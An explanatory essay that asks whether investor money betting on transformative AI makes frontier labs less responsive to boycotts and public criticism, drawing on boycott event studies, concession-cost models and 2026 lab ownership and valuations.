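# Does investor money betting on AGI protect AI labs from reputational pressure?

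## How public criticism reaches a company's decisions, and why AI labs might feel it less

Reputational pressure is public criticism, boycotts or protest meant to change a company's conduct by making others think less of it. Campaigners have used it on car makers, fast-food chains and record labels, and in recent years on frontier labs, the companies (or divisions of companies) that train the most capable general AI models. The insulation claim is that the way investors fund these labs makes them less responsive to such pressure than a listed consumer firm, such as a restaurant chain whose shares trade on a stock exchange. The opposing claim is that a lab needs to keep investors' good opinion because it has to keep asking them for money.

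The claim that investor money insulates AI labs from reputational pressure starts from an observation in the title of an April 2026 Axios article, *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them*. Pew found that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, and Gallup found that only 22% of Gen Z were excited about it. The heads of the labs still kept to their message. Dario Amodei, who runs Claude's maker, Anthropic, again warned of a "serious employment crisis" just after his company unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners got access. Axios suggested that the labs may regret this approach when they go public and have to show shareholders growing revenue every quarter.

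Axios's evidence is about how executives talk. The article gives no example of a lab turning down a campaign's demand, and it does not link the labs' attitude to their funding. It also describes a 20-year-old student who felt she had to learn to use AI to compete for jobs, even if doing so conflicted with her ethics. This suggests a rival explanation, that a company can ignore people's dislike of its product if they keep using it, whoever its investors are. Hostility had grown by November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on self-improving AI, but investors still bought $81 billion of the shares.

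### When a company gives in

Researchers commonly explain a company's response to a campaign by comparing two costs. The disruption cost is what the campaign costs the company for as long as it refuses the demand, and the concession cost is what granting the demand would cost. The company tends to concede when the disruption cost is larger. Suppose a campaign costs a restaurant chain $1 million a month in lost sales and managers' time, and the managers expect it to last two years. The expected disruption cost is $24 million, so they would probably grant a demand that costs $10 million and refuse one that costs $100 million.

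Joseph Luders of Yeshiva University worked the model out in a book on the US civil rights movement. In its last chapter, Luders (2010), in *Conclusion*, argued that the relative size of the two costs generally predicts how a target responds. Turner and De Fazio, in *Vacillators or Resisters?*, set out his four predictions:

| | Low concession cost | High concession cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Low disruption cost** | Conformer: follows local custom | Resister: holds out firmly |
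| **High disruption cost** | Accommodator: grants the demand | Vacillator: swings between token concessions, negotiation and repression |

Luders added that targets differ in vulnerability, so the same tactic from the same movement can hurt one company badly and another hardly at all. Under the insulation claim, labs belong in the top row because criticism does them little harm. But a lab may also refuse a demand because meeting it would be very expensive, for instance if campaigners want it to stop training new models. A refusal alone therefore cannot show that a lab is insulated. Showing that would require comparing labs with other companies that faced similarly expensive demands.

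The model also leaves out conviction. Turner and De Fazio tested it on the government of Northern Ireland in 1968, when the home affairs minister, William Craig, faced mounting disruption from civil rights marches and threats from loyalist groups if he allowed them. By Luders's table, he should have vacillated. Craig instead resisted throughout and lost his post as a result. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should also include ideological and emotional costs. One politician is thin evidence about companies, but the point matters for labs whose founders have strong beliefs about AI and also control the company. Even the basic mechanism, that protest wins concessions through disruption costs, is "widely assumed but less often tested", according to Banerjee and Case (2019) in *The Leverage of Protest*.

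Criticism can harm a company only if it reaches someone who is able to hurt the company. King (2011), in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, distinguishes market disruption, which makes it harder for the target to earn or use money, from mediated disruption, in which the press and other third parties damage its image. Each can strengthen the other, since a boycott that moves the share price may attract reporters, whose coverage may bring the boycott more supporters.

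This damage reaches managers in five ways. Customers can stop buying, which cuts revenue. Traders who expect lower profits sell their shares, and the falling share price makes the company's owners poorer, including any managers who hold shares. Staff may quit or refuse certain work, and good recruits may go elsewhere. Regulators and elected officials, who answer to the same public, may open investigations or withhold permits. When the company tries to raise new money, investors may decline or agree only at a lower share price.

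The argument that investor money protects AI labs applies to pressure through customers, the share price and investors. It has little bearing on pressure through staff and officials. Officials can do a lab real harm, because labs need data centres to train and run their models however patient their investors are. Axios, citing CNBC, reported that opponents blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth over $150 billion in 2025. In Missouri, a $6 billion project failed after voters removed half the city council over it.

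### From cage-free eggs to AI safety

In 2023 a researcher who had studied the history of several social movements proposed that AI safety advocates copy the corporate campaigns of the animal-welfare movement. Animal advocates had won about 3,000 company policies in ten years. Of the companies that had promised to go cage-free by the end of 2022, 88% had done so. The researcher thought pressure had also worked elsewhere, since activists had disrupted the supply of lethal-injection drugs and probably hastened the move of Starbucks and other chains into Fair Trade certification. The researcher suggested filling the gap between AI safety's policy institutes and its small protest groups with organisations whose permanent staff would press particular companies, in public if friendly meetings failed.

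A campaigner who had recently left such work at The Humane League, an animal charity, replied that campaigns may succeed only where they can plausibly cost the company more than giving in would. A food company can switch to cage-free eggs within months and then pays a low double-digit percentage more for a single ingredient. That cost is small and limited, but the campaigner doubted that the cost of safety concessions in AI has a limit. Google held over 90% of web search, yet the release of a competitor's chatbot, ChatGPT, set off a "code red" at the company. If falling slightly behind is that alarming, a campaign would have to threaten enormous losses before a lab slowed down in response. The campaigner based this view on experience and had not done a statistical analysis.

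The researcher drew the opposite conclusion from the same argument. If a delay of a few months could lose a company the race, then a campaign that can cause such a delay has a powerful threat. The campaigner accepted the point and became much less certain of the original objection.

A little algebra shows where this leaves the two of them. Let *V* be the value of winning the race. Suppose the campaign lowers the lab's chance of winning by *d* and also costs it *s* in lost sales, while conceding would lower the chance by *c* and cost *k* in ordinary expenses. The lab does better to concede when

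*s* + *dV* > *k* + *cV*.

When *V* is very large, *s* and *k* hardly matter, and the comparison depends almost entirely on whether *d* exceeds *c*. A huge prize therefore protects a lab from campaigns that only reduce sales, but not from those that drive away researchers, delay data centres or deter investors from funding the next model.

Campaigners also need a demand that somebody can check. Cage-free eggs had a certified standard, but in 2023 nobody had settled what an external audit of an AI model should contain, and the campaigner expected companies to prefer vague promises for that reason. Tyler Johnston raised a related worry in *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns*, which is that campaigns can easily reward a company for looking better without being better. His example was an advertising campaign that quoted lab leaders' warnings of catastrophe against them,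 which gives leaders a reason to stop warning. A lab that reacted this way would be responding to reputational pressure without becoming safer.

### The insulation claim and its premises

A private company raises capital by selling new shares to chosen investors at a negotiated price, in what are called funding rounds. Its valuation is the price per share multiplied by the number of shares. A "pre-money" valuation excludes the money being raised. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was seeking a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion in late 2026, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Investors who put $20 billion into OpenAI on those terms would own about 1.6% of it.

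Some backers are strategic investors, which also gain from their own business with the company. Amazon, for example, owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Cash burn is how much more cash a company spends than it takes in over a period. It differs from an accounting loss because some expenses, such as paying staff in shares, use no cash.

With these terms the insulation claim can be set out as an argument:

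1. Listed consumer firms yield to campaigns largely because their share price falls.
2. Frontier labs have ample private capital and no daily share price.
3. Strategic investors have business reasons to stay with a lab through a scandal.
4. Investors value a lab for its chance of winning a distant prize, transformative AI (AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution), and lost sales today barely touch that chance.

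Therefore labs yield less than listed consumer firms do to the same criticism.

Some research supports the premise about share prices. King cites three studies from the 1980s and 1990s which suggest that a falling share price makes managers pay attention to a boycott and give in. His own earlier work put more weight on press coverage and damage to the company's reputation. Bad press can also reach the managers of a private company. If it influences managers even when the share price doesn't fall, having no share price protects a lab much less.

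Labs differ in how much capital they have. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, published before the listing, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) read the company's share prospectus as showing that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. OpenAI, by contrast, was burning billions of dollars a month. Organisation researchers call a reserve like Anthropic's slack, meaning spare resources that let a company absorb a shock without changing course. King found that slack helped companies avoid market disruption when activists called a boycott.

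Strategic investors can have a lot at stake in an AI lab's valuation. Amazon, for example, booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because a new funding round had raised the valuation (Fortune, 2026). Such an investor has strong reason to help the company through a bad month, but also to fear anything that would lower the valuation, so its stake could either protect the lab from reputational pressure or add to it.

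As for the distant prize, Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals without it. That supports the idea that investors are buying a stake in a race. But they are also buying a business that had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), and some of them were asking in November whether its sales could keep growing so fast. If the premise about a distant prize holds, it should hold for listed labs as well as private ones.

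### The opposing claim

An established restaurant chain funds itself from sales. When its share price drops, its owners are poorer, but the restaurants stay open and the company may not need to sell new shares for years. A lab that burns cash quickly has to keep raising money from investors, who can refuse each time. On this view, the labs have exchanged dependence on millions of customers for dependence on a much smaller number of funds and technology companies, any of which may worry about lawsuits, regulation or its own reputation.

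OpenAI's latest funding round shows its dependence on investors. In September 2026 the company wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. By December it was struggling to close a round of up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which relays the Financial Times. Exame gives financial reasons: OpenAI's operating loss for the latest quarter was about $13.5 billion against Anthropic's $567 million, and investors had cooled on AI shares generally. It does not mention public criticism. The episode is good evidence that investors can put pressure on a lab, but it doesn't show that campaigners can get them to do so.

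Both claims could be true of the same lab if its investors would ignore a consumer boycott but be alarmed by a criminal investigation or a serious accident.

### Who owns the labs

The premise that labs have no daily share price was roughly true of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in 2025, but it no longer fits most of the field. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, merged with his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX listed on 12 June at a value of $1.77 trillion (Mawson, 2026, *Elon Musk raises his $75bn in world record listing*). Anthropic listed on 19 November, and its seven founders together kept about 10% of the company, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The table's information on OpenAI's backers draws on a December 2025 list in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*.

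| Lab | Ownership in December 2026 | Daily share price |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private; backers include Microsoft, SoftBank, Nvidia and Thrive Capital; plans to list in the first half of 2027 | None |
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq; founders hold about 10%; Amazon and Google are large shareholders | Its own |
| xAI | Part of listed SpaceX | SpaceX's |
| Google DeepMind | Part of listed Alphabet, Google's parent | Alphabet's |
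| Meta's AI lab | Part of listed Meta | Meta's |

A parent company's share price is a crude way to judge its AI lab. finanzen.at's *What SpaceX Actually Owns, Ranked* (2026) explains that SpaceX reports the former xAI in a segment called Super Intelligence, together with the social network X and the coding company Cursor. SpaceX's shares also cover its rocket business. Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising. A scandal could therefore be serious for one of these labs but barely affect its parent's share price. Anthropic is the only one of the five labs whose own shares trade every day, and by December 2026 they had been trading for only weeks.

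## What boycotts do to the share prices of listed companies

The insulation claim assumes that listed consumer firms give in to campaigns largely because their share price falls. This would require boycotts to lower share prices enough to worry managers, but researchers have found that the falls are small on average. They know less about why managers give in, though most of the evidence points to press coverage rather than the share price.

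### How an event study works

When a share falls on the day activists announce a boycott, the boycott may not be the reason, since the whole market may have fallen that day. Researchers deal with this by using an event study. It compares a share's actual return (the percentage change in its price) with the return it would probably have had if nothing had happened to the company. For his 2011 study of boycotts, King calculated the difference in three steps:

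1. He took the 239 days before the boycott and estimated how the share usually moved with the market: expected return = α + β × market return. Beta (β) measures how strongly the share responds to the market, so a share with a beta of 1.2 tends to rise 1.2% when the market rises 1%. The constant (α) is the return to expect on a day when the market does not move.
2. He subtracted the expected return from the actual return on each day. The remainder is the abnormal return, the part of the price change that the movement of the whole market does not explain.
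3. He added the abnormal returns for the day of the announcement and the day after. The sum is the cumulative abnormal return.

Suppose a share has a beta of 1.2 and a constant of zero, and activists announce a boycott on day 1.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Market return | +0.5% | −0.2% |
| Expected return (1.2 × market return) | +0.6% | −0.24% |
| Actual return | −0.1% | −0.5% |
| Abnormal return (actual minus expected) | −0.7% | −0.26% |

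The cumulative abnormal return is −0.7% − 0.26% = −0.96%. The share lost only about 0.6% over the two days, but the market rose, so a share like this should have gained a little.

King kept the period to two days because a longer one lets in more unrelated news. For the same reason, he dropped cases in which the company announced its earnings, replaced an executive or made other important news at the time. But a two-day figure misses damage that builds up over months. It also misses any earlier fall that happened because investors knew a boycott was coming.

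An abnormal return reflects what investors expect the boycott to do to the company's future profits. This is close to the disruption cost, but it also includes the chance that the company will give in and pay for what the campaigners want. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has an abnormal return of −0.46%, a loss of $46 million. If investors see a one-in-four chance that it will grant a demand costing $100 million, that chance accounts for $25 million of the loss. The other $21 million comes from the harm they expect if the company refuses.

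### How far prices fall

Two researchers studied 342 protests against listed American companies, using New York Times reports from 1962 to 1990. They measured returns from 20 days before each protest to five days after it, since word of a protest often spreads in advance. The average cumulative abnormal return was −1.03%. But 68 of the protests coincided with other company news, such as an acquisition or layoffs, and the average was −0.40% without them.

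King studied 133 boycotts between 1990 and 2005 that at least one of five national newspapers reported. Some were aimed at several companies, so there were 189 targets in total, and he had complete data for 177 of them. The average cumulative abnormal return for those 177 was −0.46%.

Boycotts now spread mostly through social media. *Ideology-Driven Social Media Opinions and Market Responses to Polarizing Boycotts* (Li, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, measures how share prices respond to them. From the daily trending topics on Twitter (now X) between April 2016 and October 2022, Li selected 125 boycotts of 58 companies over politically divisive issues such as abortion, gun policy and COVID-19. Liberals were behind 80 of them and conservatives behind 45. Li used a simpler method than King's, subtracting the market's return from the share's without adjusting for beta.

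| Sample | Period measured | Average return relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| 342 protests, 1962–1990 | 20 days before to 5 days after | −1.03% |
| The 274 of these protests without other company news | 20 days before to 5 days after | −0.40% |
| King: 177 boycott targets, 1990–2005 | Announcement day and the day after | −0.46% |
| Li: 125 polarizing boycotts, 2016–2022 | 7 trading days | about −1% |
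| Li: the same boycotts | 60 trading days | about −2.3% |

Even these small averages are uncertain. King reports his average as significant at the 5% level, but returns varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 3.62 percentage points. With 177 companies, that implies a standard error of about 0.27 points, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere between −1% and roughly zero. Li's seven-day result is significant only at the 10% level, so if boycotts had no effect, chance would still produce an average this far from zero up to one time in ten.

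The 60-day figure is more troubling for companies, because Li saw no sign that prices recovered during that time. It is also harder to interpret. Many things can affect a company's share price over three months, and with only 125 boycotts, a few companies that did badly for other reasons could move the average.

In Li's data, the average also overstates the typical loss. Three trading days after a boycott began to trend, the average return relative to the market was −0.59%, but the median was only −0.06%. A quarter of the companies beat the market by about 2% or more. Some boycotts coincided with large losses, but around half did no visible harm to the share price in the first few days.

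One reason may be that a boycott over a divisive issue sometimes leads the company's supporters to buy more of its products, which researchers call a buycott. Li cites one study in which an American boycott of French wine during the Iraq War led to a lasting fall in sales, and three more recent ones in which buycotts offset the losses.

The samples could bias the averages in either direction. They contain only boycotts and protests that reached a national newspaper or trended online, and the many that drew little attention probably did less damage. But a company that gives in as soon as campaigners threaten it may never face a public boycott, so the studies could miss some of the most successful campaigns.

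Even a small percentage fall in a company's share price can lose shareholders a lot of money. The typical company in Li's sample had a market value of about $47 billion, so a 1% fall cost its shareholders around $470 million. Managers could withdraw an advertisement for far less, so if they believed that doing so would reverse the fall, they would have a strong reason to give in.

### Two extreme cases

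The best-known recent consumer boycotts came after Li's sample ends. In spring 2023, the beer brand Bud Light ran a promotion with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender influencer, and the retailer Target released a Pride Month product range. Conservative public figures called for boycotts of both, and one said the aim was to make Pride "toxic for brands". Li recounts that the share prices of Target and Bud Light's owner, Anheuser-Busch InBev, then fell, and that analysts downgraded both companies.

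In 1991 Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, dismissed its gay and lesbian employees after a memo from its chief executive. Activists protested at its restaurants and organised a national boycott. In January of that year its shares fell 26% below their expected return, although there was no evidence that it had lost sales. Shareholders then put forward a resolution to make the company adopt a non-discrimination policy. Other news may have contributed to a fall measured over a whole month, but the case is close to the insulation claim's account of a listed consumer firm, in which investors take fright before customers do any visible damage and then put pressure on managers.

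Cases like these probably influence how managers see boycotts more than the averages do. A manager who fears becoming the next Bud Light might give in to a campaign whose expected cost is small. That would be an effect of having a public share price that average abnormal returns would not capture. But people remember these cases because they were unusual. Basing the insulation claim on a comparison between AI labs and Cracker Barrel in 1991 would greatly overstate the pressure that a listed company normally faces.

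### Which companies lose most

Campaigners had little control over how the share price first reacted. King found that the size of the organisation behind a boycott, public demonstrations and celebrity support made no significant difference. The target's size and reputation mattered more. His estimates imply that shares in a company with twice as many employees as another fell about half a percentage point further. Shares in companies that ranked highly on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most admired companies did about 2.6 points better than shares in companies not on the list.

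A good reputation protected companies only at first. Boycotts of the most admired companies received 4.4 times as much press coverage after the announcement as boycotts of unranked ones, and each earlier article about a boycott made the share price's reaction to a new day of coverage about 0.7 points worse. Few boycotts built up much coverage, though, since the average one received less than one further article after the announcement.

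The subject of a campaign can also affect how share prices respond. In the study of protests between 1962 and 1990, returns were about 4 points lower when the protest concerned the treatment of workers and about 5.5 points lower when it concerned consumers' complaints. The number of protesters made no significant difference. The study's explanation is that a company depends directly on its workers and customers, so investors take their discontent as a warning about future profits. Many demands on AI labs, such as slowing down or accepting outside audits, are mainly about risks to the wider public, so even a listed lab's share price might react less to an AI safety protest than to a dispute with its staff or paying customers.

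Li's results also suggest that investors respond mainly to financial information. Share prices fell further when more of the people posting about a company's shares had the same politics as the boycotters. This pattern came mostly from posts that discussed the company's finances, while posts that only stated a political opinion had no significant association with returns. Li also found that prices fell mainly when most of the company's employees shared the boycotters' politics, and suggests that investors may have expected staff to become less productive. This evidence is weak because Li inferred employees' politics from how their county or state had voted, but it suggests that a boycott can harm a company through its staff as well as its sales.

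### Slack as a buffer

A company with slack can pay for lawyers and advertising and absorb lost sales without cutting anything important, and investors who know this have less reason to sell. One of King's two measures of slack was free cash flow, which he defined as operating income plus depreciation, divided by the number of shares. The other was the ratio of long-term debt to shareholders' equity, since a company with little debt can borrow more easily in an emergency.

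Companies with more free cash flow suffered smaller falls, a statistically significant result. The debt ratio had no statistically significant effect, but debt may still matter. In King's data, the debt ratio was closely correlated (0.81) with the market-to-book ratio, another variable in his model, which made its separate effect hard to estimate.

The protection from cash flow was also slight. An extra $10 of free cash flow per share reduced the fall by about 0.02 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation reduced it by about 0.3 points, but the standard deviation was nine times the average, which suggests that a few companies with very high cash flow per share could account for much of the result. In the study of protests, a similar measure, cash flow compared with the industry average, had no significant protective effect.

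King's data also include a result that counts against the insulation claim: companies with more free cash flow were slightly more likely to concede. This may be because a rich company can afford to grant a boycott's demand as well as to sit the boycott out. The effect is small and only just significant, so it doesn't show that rich companies are easier to pressure. Still, it means we can't infer that a company will refuse to change from evidence that it survived a boycott comfortably.

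King's measure is also hard to apply to AI labs. It counts the cash a company earns from its business, but much of a lab's cash may come from investors. A lab with large operating losses would score badly on free cash flow even if it had billions of dollars in the bank.

### Which boycotts win concessions

About a quarter of the boycotted companies in King's earlier research gave in to the activists' demands, according to the Scholars Strategy Network, an organisation of academics that lists his work. That research, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008), examined why some companies concede and others do not. He expected boycotts to work by threatening a company's income and reputation through press coverage, and to work best against companies whose sales or reputation had recently declined.

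Among American boycotts reported in newspapers from 1990 to 2005, those that attracted a lot of press attention were more likely to succeed, especially if the company had already suffered attacks on its reputation and falling sales, according to the summary in civilresistance.info's *Brayden King*. The size of the share price reaction did not affect how likely the company was to concede.

King's 2011 model of which boycotted companies conceded within six months casts serious doubt on the premise that listed companies yield largely because their share price falls. Companies whose shares had fallen abnormally seemed somewhat more likely to concede, but this result was significant only at the 10% level. It was no longer significant once King accounted for the number of newspaper reports, which was itself significant. He concluded that press coverage influences managers directly, by making them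 fear for the company's image, and indirectly, because continued coverage makes investors lose confidence.

The estimated effect of the share price was 0.10 in both versions of the model, with the same margin of error, so the result changed only in crossing the conventional threshold for statistical significance. King's data therefore leave open whether a falling share price has some influence of its own. They give more support to the influence of newspaper coverage, but may overstate it, because newspapers write more about serious disputes, and companies may concede in those disputes for other reasons, such as pressure from staff or the threat of a lawsuit.

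The 1997 boycott of Disney shows how closely media coverage and share prices can be connected. The National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted the company over its poor record of hiring Latino executives, and all five newspapers in King's study covered the story. Disney's sales remained strong, but its shares fell 3.48% below their expected level as the coverage continued. Disney eventually said it would promote eight Latinos to senior positions, and the coalition ended the boycott. Disney's managers could have been reacting to the share price, the headlines or both. The demand was also fairly inexpensive to meet, which alone makes a concession more likely under the cost model.

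Companies in Li's newer sample seldom backed down. Li read news articles and social media posts from the weeks after each boycott and sorted the companies' responses into four groups:

| Response | Boycotts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed silent | 51 | 41% |
| Explained the decision or added context | 41 | 33% |
| Reversed course | 19 | 15% |
| Defended or repeated the decision | 14 | 11% |

The 15% of companies that reversed course can't be compared directly with King's 25%, because Li followed companies for a shorter time and looked only at divisive political issues. On such issues, a reversal may provoke a boycott from the other side, which gives companies more reason not to concede. Li also found no significant difference in returns between companies that reversed course and companies that said nothing. This is far from conclusive, because there were only 19 reversals and companies may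 have reversed course in the worst cases, where prices would otherwise have fallen further. Still, these figures give managers little reason to think that conceding helps the share price.

Most of these companies did not give in, even though all of them are listed and their share prices are public. So an AI lab that ignores a boycott may be behaving much as a listed company would. The labs' rapid growth could also explain any resistance they show. If boycotts work best against companies whose sales are already falling, campaigners should expect difficulty with any company whose sales are rising quickly, whether it is funded by private investors or the stock market.

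### Comparing private and listed companies

None of these studies can show how private companies behave. King and Li both had to limit their studies to boycotts of listed companies, because an event study needs a daily share price. So even if boycotts had a very large effect on share prices, we would not know whether private companies in the same position would have given in less often.

A direct test would compare how often private and listed companies concede to boycotts, which doesn't require share prices. Researchers could collect boycotts of both kinds of company and record the demand, the press coverage and the outcome. They would need to compare demands that were similarly expensive to meet and companies of similar size, because large companies attract more coverage and are more likely to be listed. If the insulation claim is right, private companies should concede less often than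 listed ones that face the same demand and the same amount of bad press.

King's 2011 data contain one rough substitute for this comparison. About 42% of the boycott targets were subsidiaries of larger companies, and a subsidiary usually has no share price of its own. Subsidiaries were significantly more likely to concede than other targets, and this was one of the largest differences in the model. If a company's own share price were the main reason it conceded, subsidiaries should have been less likely to concede.

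King included this variable only as a control, and the result is weak evidence about private companies because the subsidiaries' parents were listed. The parents' managers could still worry about their own shares and order a subsidiary to settle, whereas a private company has no listed parent to give such an order. A large group may also lose little by granting a demand that affects only one of its brands. The result is more relevant to a lab owned by a listed group, as Google DeepMind is. A boycott that barely moves the parent's share price could still succeed if the parent sees the lab's dispute as a nuisance it can easily end, but a parent that regards AI as the core of its future may not see it that way.

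## Why a price that rests on a distant prize reacts little to lost sales

Investors value a restaurant chain or a car maker mainly for what it sells, but they may value frontier labs differently. According to the insulation claim, investors pay for a lab's chance of reaching transformative AI first, and a boycott of today's chatbots hardly changes that chance. The claim holds only if investors do value labs this way and lost sales don't slow the lab's research.

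### A simple model of a lab's valuation

Suppose a lab's valuation is the sum of two parts:

*V* = *N* + *pW*

*N* is the value of the ordinary business, which is what investors would pay if the lab only ever sold products like today's. *W* is the present value of the prize, meaning what the winner's future profits would be worth today, and *p* is the lab's chance of winning it. (The earlier algebra about campaigns used *V* for the value of winning. Here *W* is the value of winning and *V* is the lab's whole valuation.)

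Suppose a lab's ordinary business is worth $250 billion (*N*) and it has a 10% chance (*p*) of winning a prize worth $10 trillion (*W*). That chance is worth $1 trillion, so the whole lab is worth $1.25 trillion, which was also the valuation OpenAI was seeking in late 2026. A boycott that permanently destroys 10% of the ordinary business costs the lab $25 billion, or 2% of its valuation. A restaurant chain with the same ordinary business and no distant prize would lose 10% of its value. But if the lab's chance of winning falls from 10% to 9%, the lab loses $100 billion, or 8%.

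How well the lab is protected depends on how much of its valuation comes from the ordinary business. In this example the share is a fifth, so losing 10% of that business lowers the valuation by 2%. If the share were half, the same boycott would lower it by 5%.

In dollars, however, the lab and the restaurant chain lose the same $25 billion. Managers who compare the disruption cost with the concession cost should still grant a demand that costs $5 billion and doesn't affect the race, however large the prize is. The prize protects the lab in other ways. Few people would notice a 2% fall in a share price that moves as much as Anthropic's, which fell nearly 9% on its second day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*. The prize also makes some concessions much more expensive. If granting the demand would lower the lab's chance of winning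 by half a percentage point, the concession would cost $50 billion, twice as much as the boycott.

### When lost sales slow the research

The example assumes that a boycott leaves *p* unchanged. This is doubtful, because sales help pay for the computing power a lab needs to train its next model. Suppose the boycott that destroys 10% of the ordinary business also lowers the chance of winning by half a percentage point. The lab's valuation then falls by 6%, with $25 billion lost from the ordinary business and $50 billion from the expected prize.

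If the chance of winning fell by a full percentage point, the total loss would be $125 billion, or 10%, and the lab would be no better protected than the restaurant chain. More generally, a lab is less sensitive to lost sales than an ordinary company only if losing 10% of its business reduces its chance of winning by less than a tenth.

Labs have to order much of their computing power before they know what they will sell. *The Average of Zero and Infinity is* (The Blind Squirrel, 2026), from a pseudonymous financial newsletter, quotes at length a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei about this risk. Amodei said that if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and earned only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He gave this as a reason not to buy so much. But a lab that orders cautiously may have too little computing to keep up with its rivals, so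 disappointing sales can hurt its prospects even if it never nears bankruptcy.

How much lost sales hurt a lab depends on its cash reserves. Anthropic had more than $130 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026, so it could easily replace a few billion dollars of lost revenue. Half a point is therefore probably too high an estimate of how much a short boycott would reduce its chances, though it may be too low for a lab that is about to run out of cash.

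### Which bad news should matter most

We can use the same made-up numbers to compare different kinds of bad news. The last row assumes investors discount future profits by 10% a year.

| News | What changes | Loss | Share of valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A boycott cuts the ordinary business by 10% | *N* falls to $225 billion | $25 billion | 2% |
| The boycott also slows research | *N* falls to $225 billion and *p* to 9.5% | $75 billion | 6% |
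| Important researchers leave for a rival | *p* falls to 9% | $100 billion | 8% |
| A new law takes a tenth of the winner's profits | *W* falls to $9 trillion | $100 billion | 8% |
| Blocked data centres delay the prize by a year | *W* falls to about $9.1 trillion | $91 billion | 7% |

The table assumes how much each event changes *p* or *W*, so it can't show that campaigners can cause such changes. A handful of resignations probably would not cut a lab's chance of winning by a tenth, from 10% to 9%. Still, the figures match the earlier algebra, in which a large prize protects a lab only from campaigns that reduce sales without changing *p* or *W*.

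A scandal that begins as a public-relations problem can later affect the prize. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* said a safety incident could hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and a loss of trust among business customers. Slower releases and regulation could lower *p* or *W*, while losing customers would mainly lower *N*. The analyst also warned that stronger safeguards could delay products or limit what Anthropic earns from its most capable models. Investors could therefore worry most about a campaign for such safeguards when it succeeds.

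Technology shares fell after the American midterm elections in November 2026 as investors expected the new Congress to crack down on the industry, WGCU reported. This fits the idea that regulation affects share prices. But investors were also worried about an AI bubble and about how companies would finance their data centres, so it is unclear how much of the fall was due to politics.

### Companies without a product

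If investors are willing to pay for a distant prize alone, the clearest sign should be a high valuation for a company with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, raised $1 billion that September at a valuation of $5 billion. In 2025 it raised another $2 billion at $32 billion and still had no product, according to the technology news site OODA Loop. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that the company had not announced a business model and that even its investors had seen little of its research. By comparison, Fortune (2025) put the value of Perplexity, whose AI search engine was already on the market, at about $9 billion.

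In the model, Safe Superintelligence has an *N* of roughly zero, so its whole valuation is *pW*. If the prize is worth $10 trillion, a price of $32 billion implies a 0.32% chance of winning. The company has no consumers, so a consumer boycott could not affect this price.

However, investors might have expected only that a larger company would buy the start-up for its researchers, or that later investors would pay more. In either case the price would depend on keeping the team together, so departures would still be more dangerous than a boycott. And $2 billion is far less than the largest labs need. Investors who make a few long-shot bets of this size may be much more careful when a lab asks for $20 billion.

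### The "donation" warning and other statements

OpenAI once warned investors that any return would be distant and uncertain. In its operating agreement, it advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", wording that the nonprofit-law expert Rose Chan Loui quoted in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. OpenAI also warned that it might never make a profit and that it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

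The agreement also capped what investors could earn, in Microsoft's case at 100 times its investment. When OpenAI introduced its capped structure, it wrote that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would owe its investors and staff. The cap limits *W* for the investor. Someone who puts in $1 billion and can receive at most $100 billion needs at least a 1% chance of the full payout to break even, before allowing for the years of waiting. Investors who accepted these terms were betting on an unlikely outcome, as premise 4 suggests.

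But the warning describes how OpenAI wanted investors to see the risk, and a company has legal reasons to put risks in writing. It doesn't explain why investors bought anyway. It was also written under an earlier corporate structure. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and said the change would help it raise the capital it needed. The wording is therefore weak evidence about how investors valued OpenAI in 2026.

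Some venture capitalists justify large bets on AI start-ups by saying that "the average of zero and infinity is infinity", according to the newsletter The Blind Squirrel. Taken literally, this would mean that bad news matters only if it makes failure certain, because any chance of an infinite prize is worth an infinite amount. The Blind Squirrel objects that such an investor would need to buy only one share, which would raise little money for data centres. It replaces infinity with a deliberately extravagant $120 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

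It is hard to predict how a valuation will react because the valuation alone doesn't show what prize and what odds investors have in mind. The $1 trillion of expected prize in the example could come from a 10% chance of $10 trillion or from a 0.83% chance of $120 trillion. If the chance of winning falls by half a percentage point, the loss is $50 billion in the first case and $600 billion in the second.

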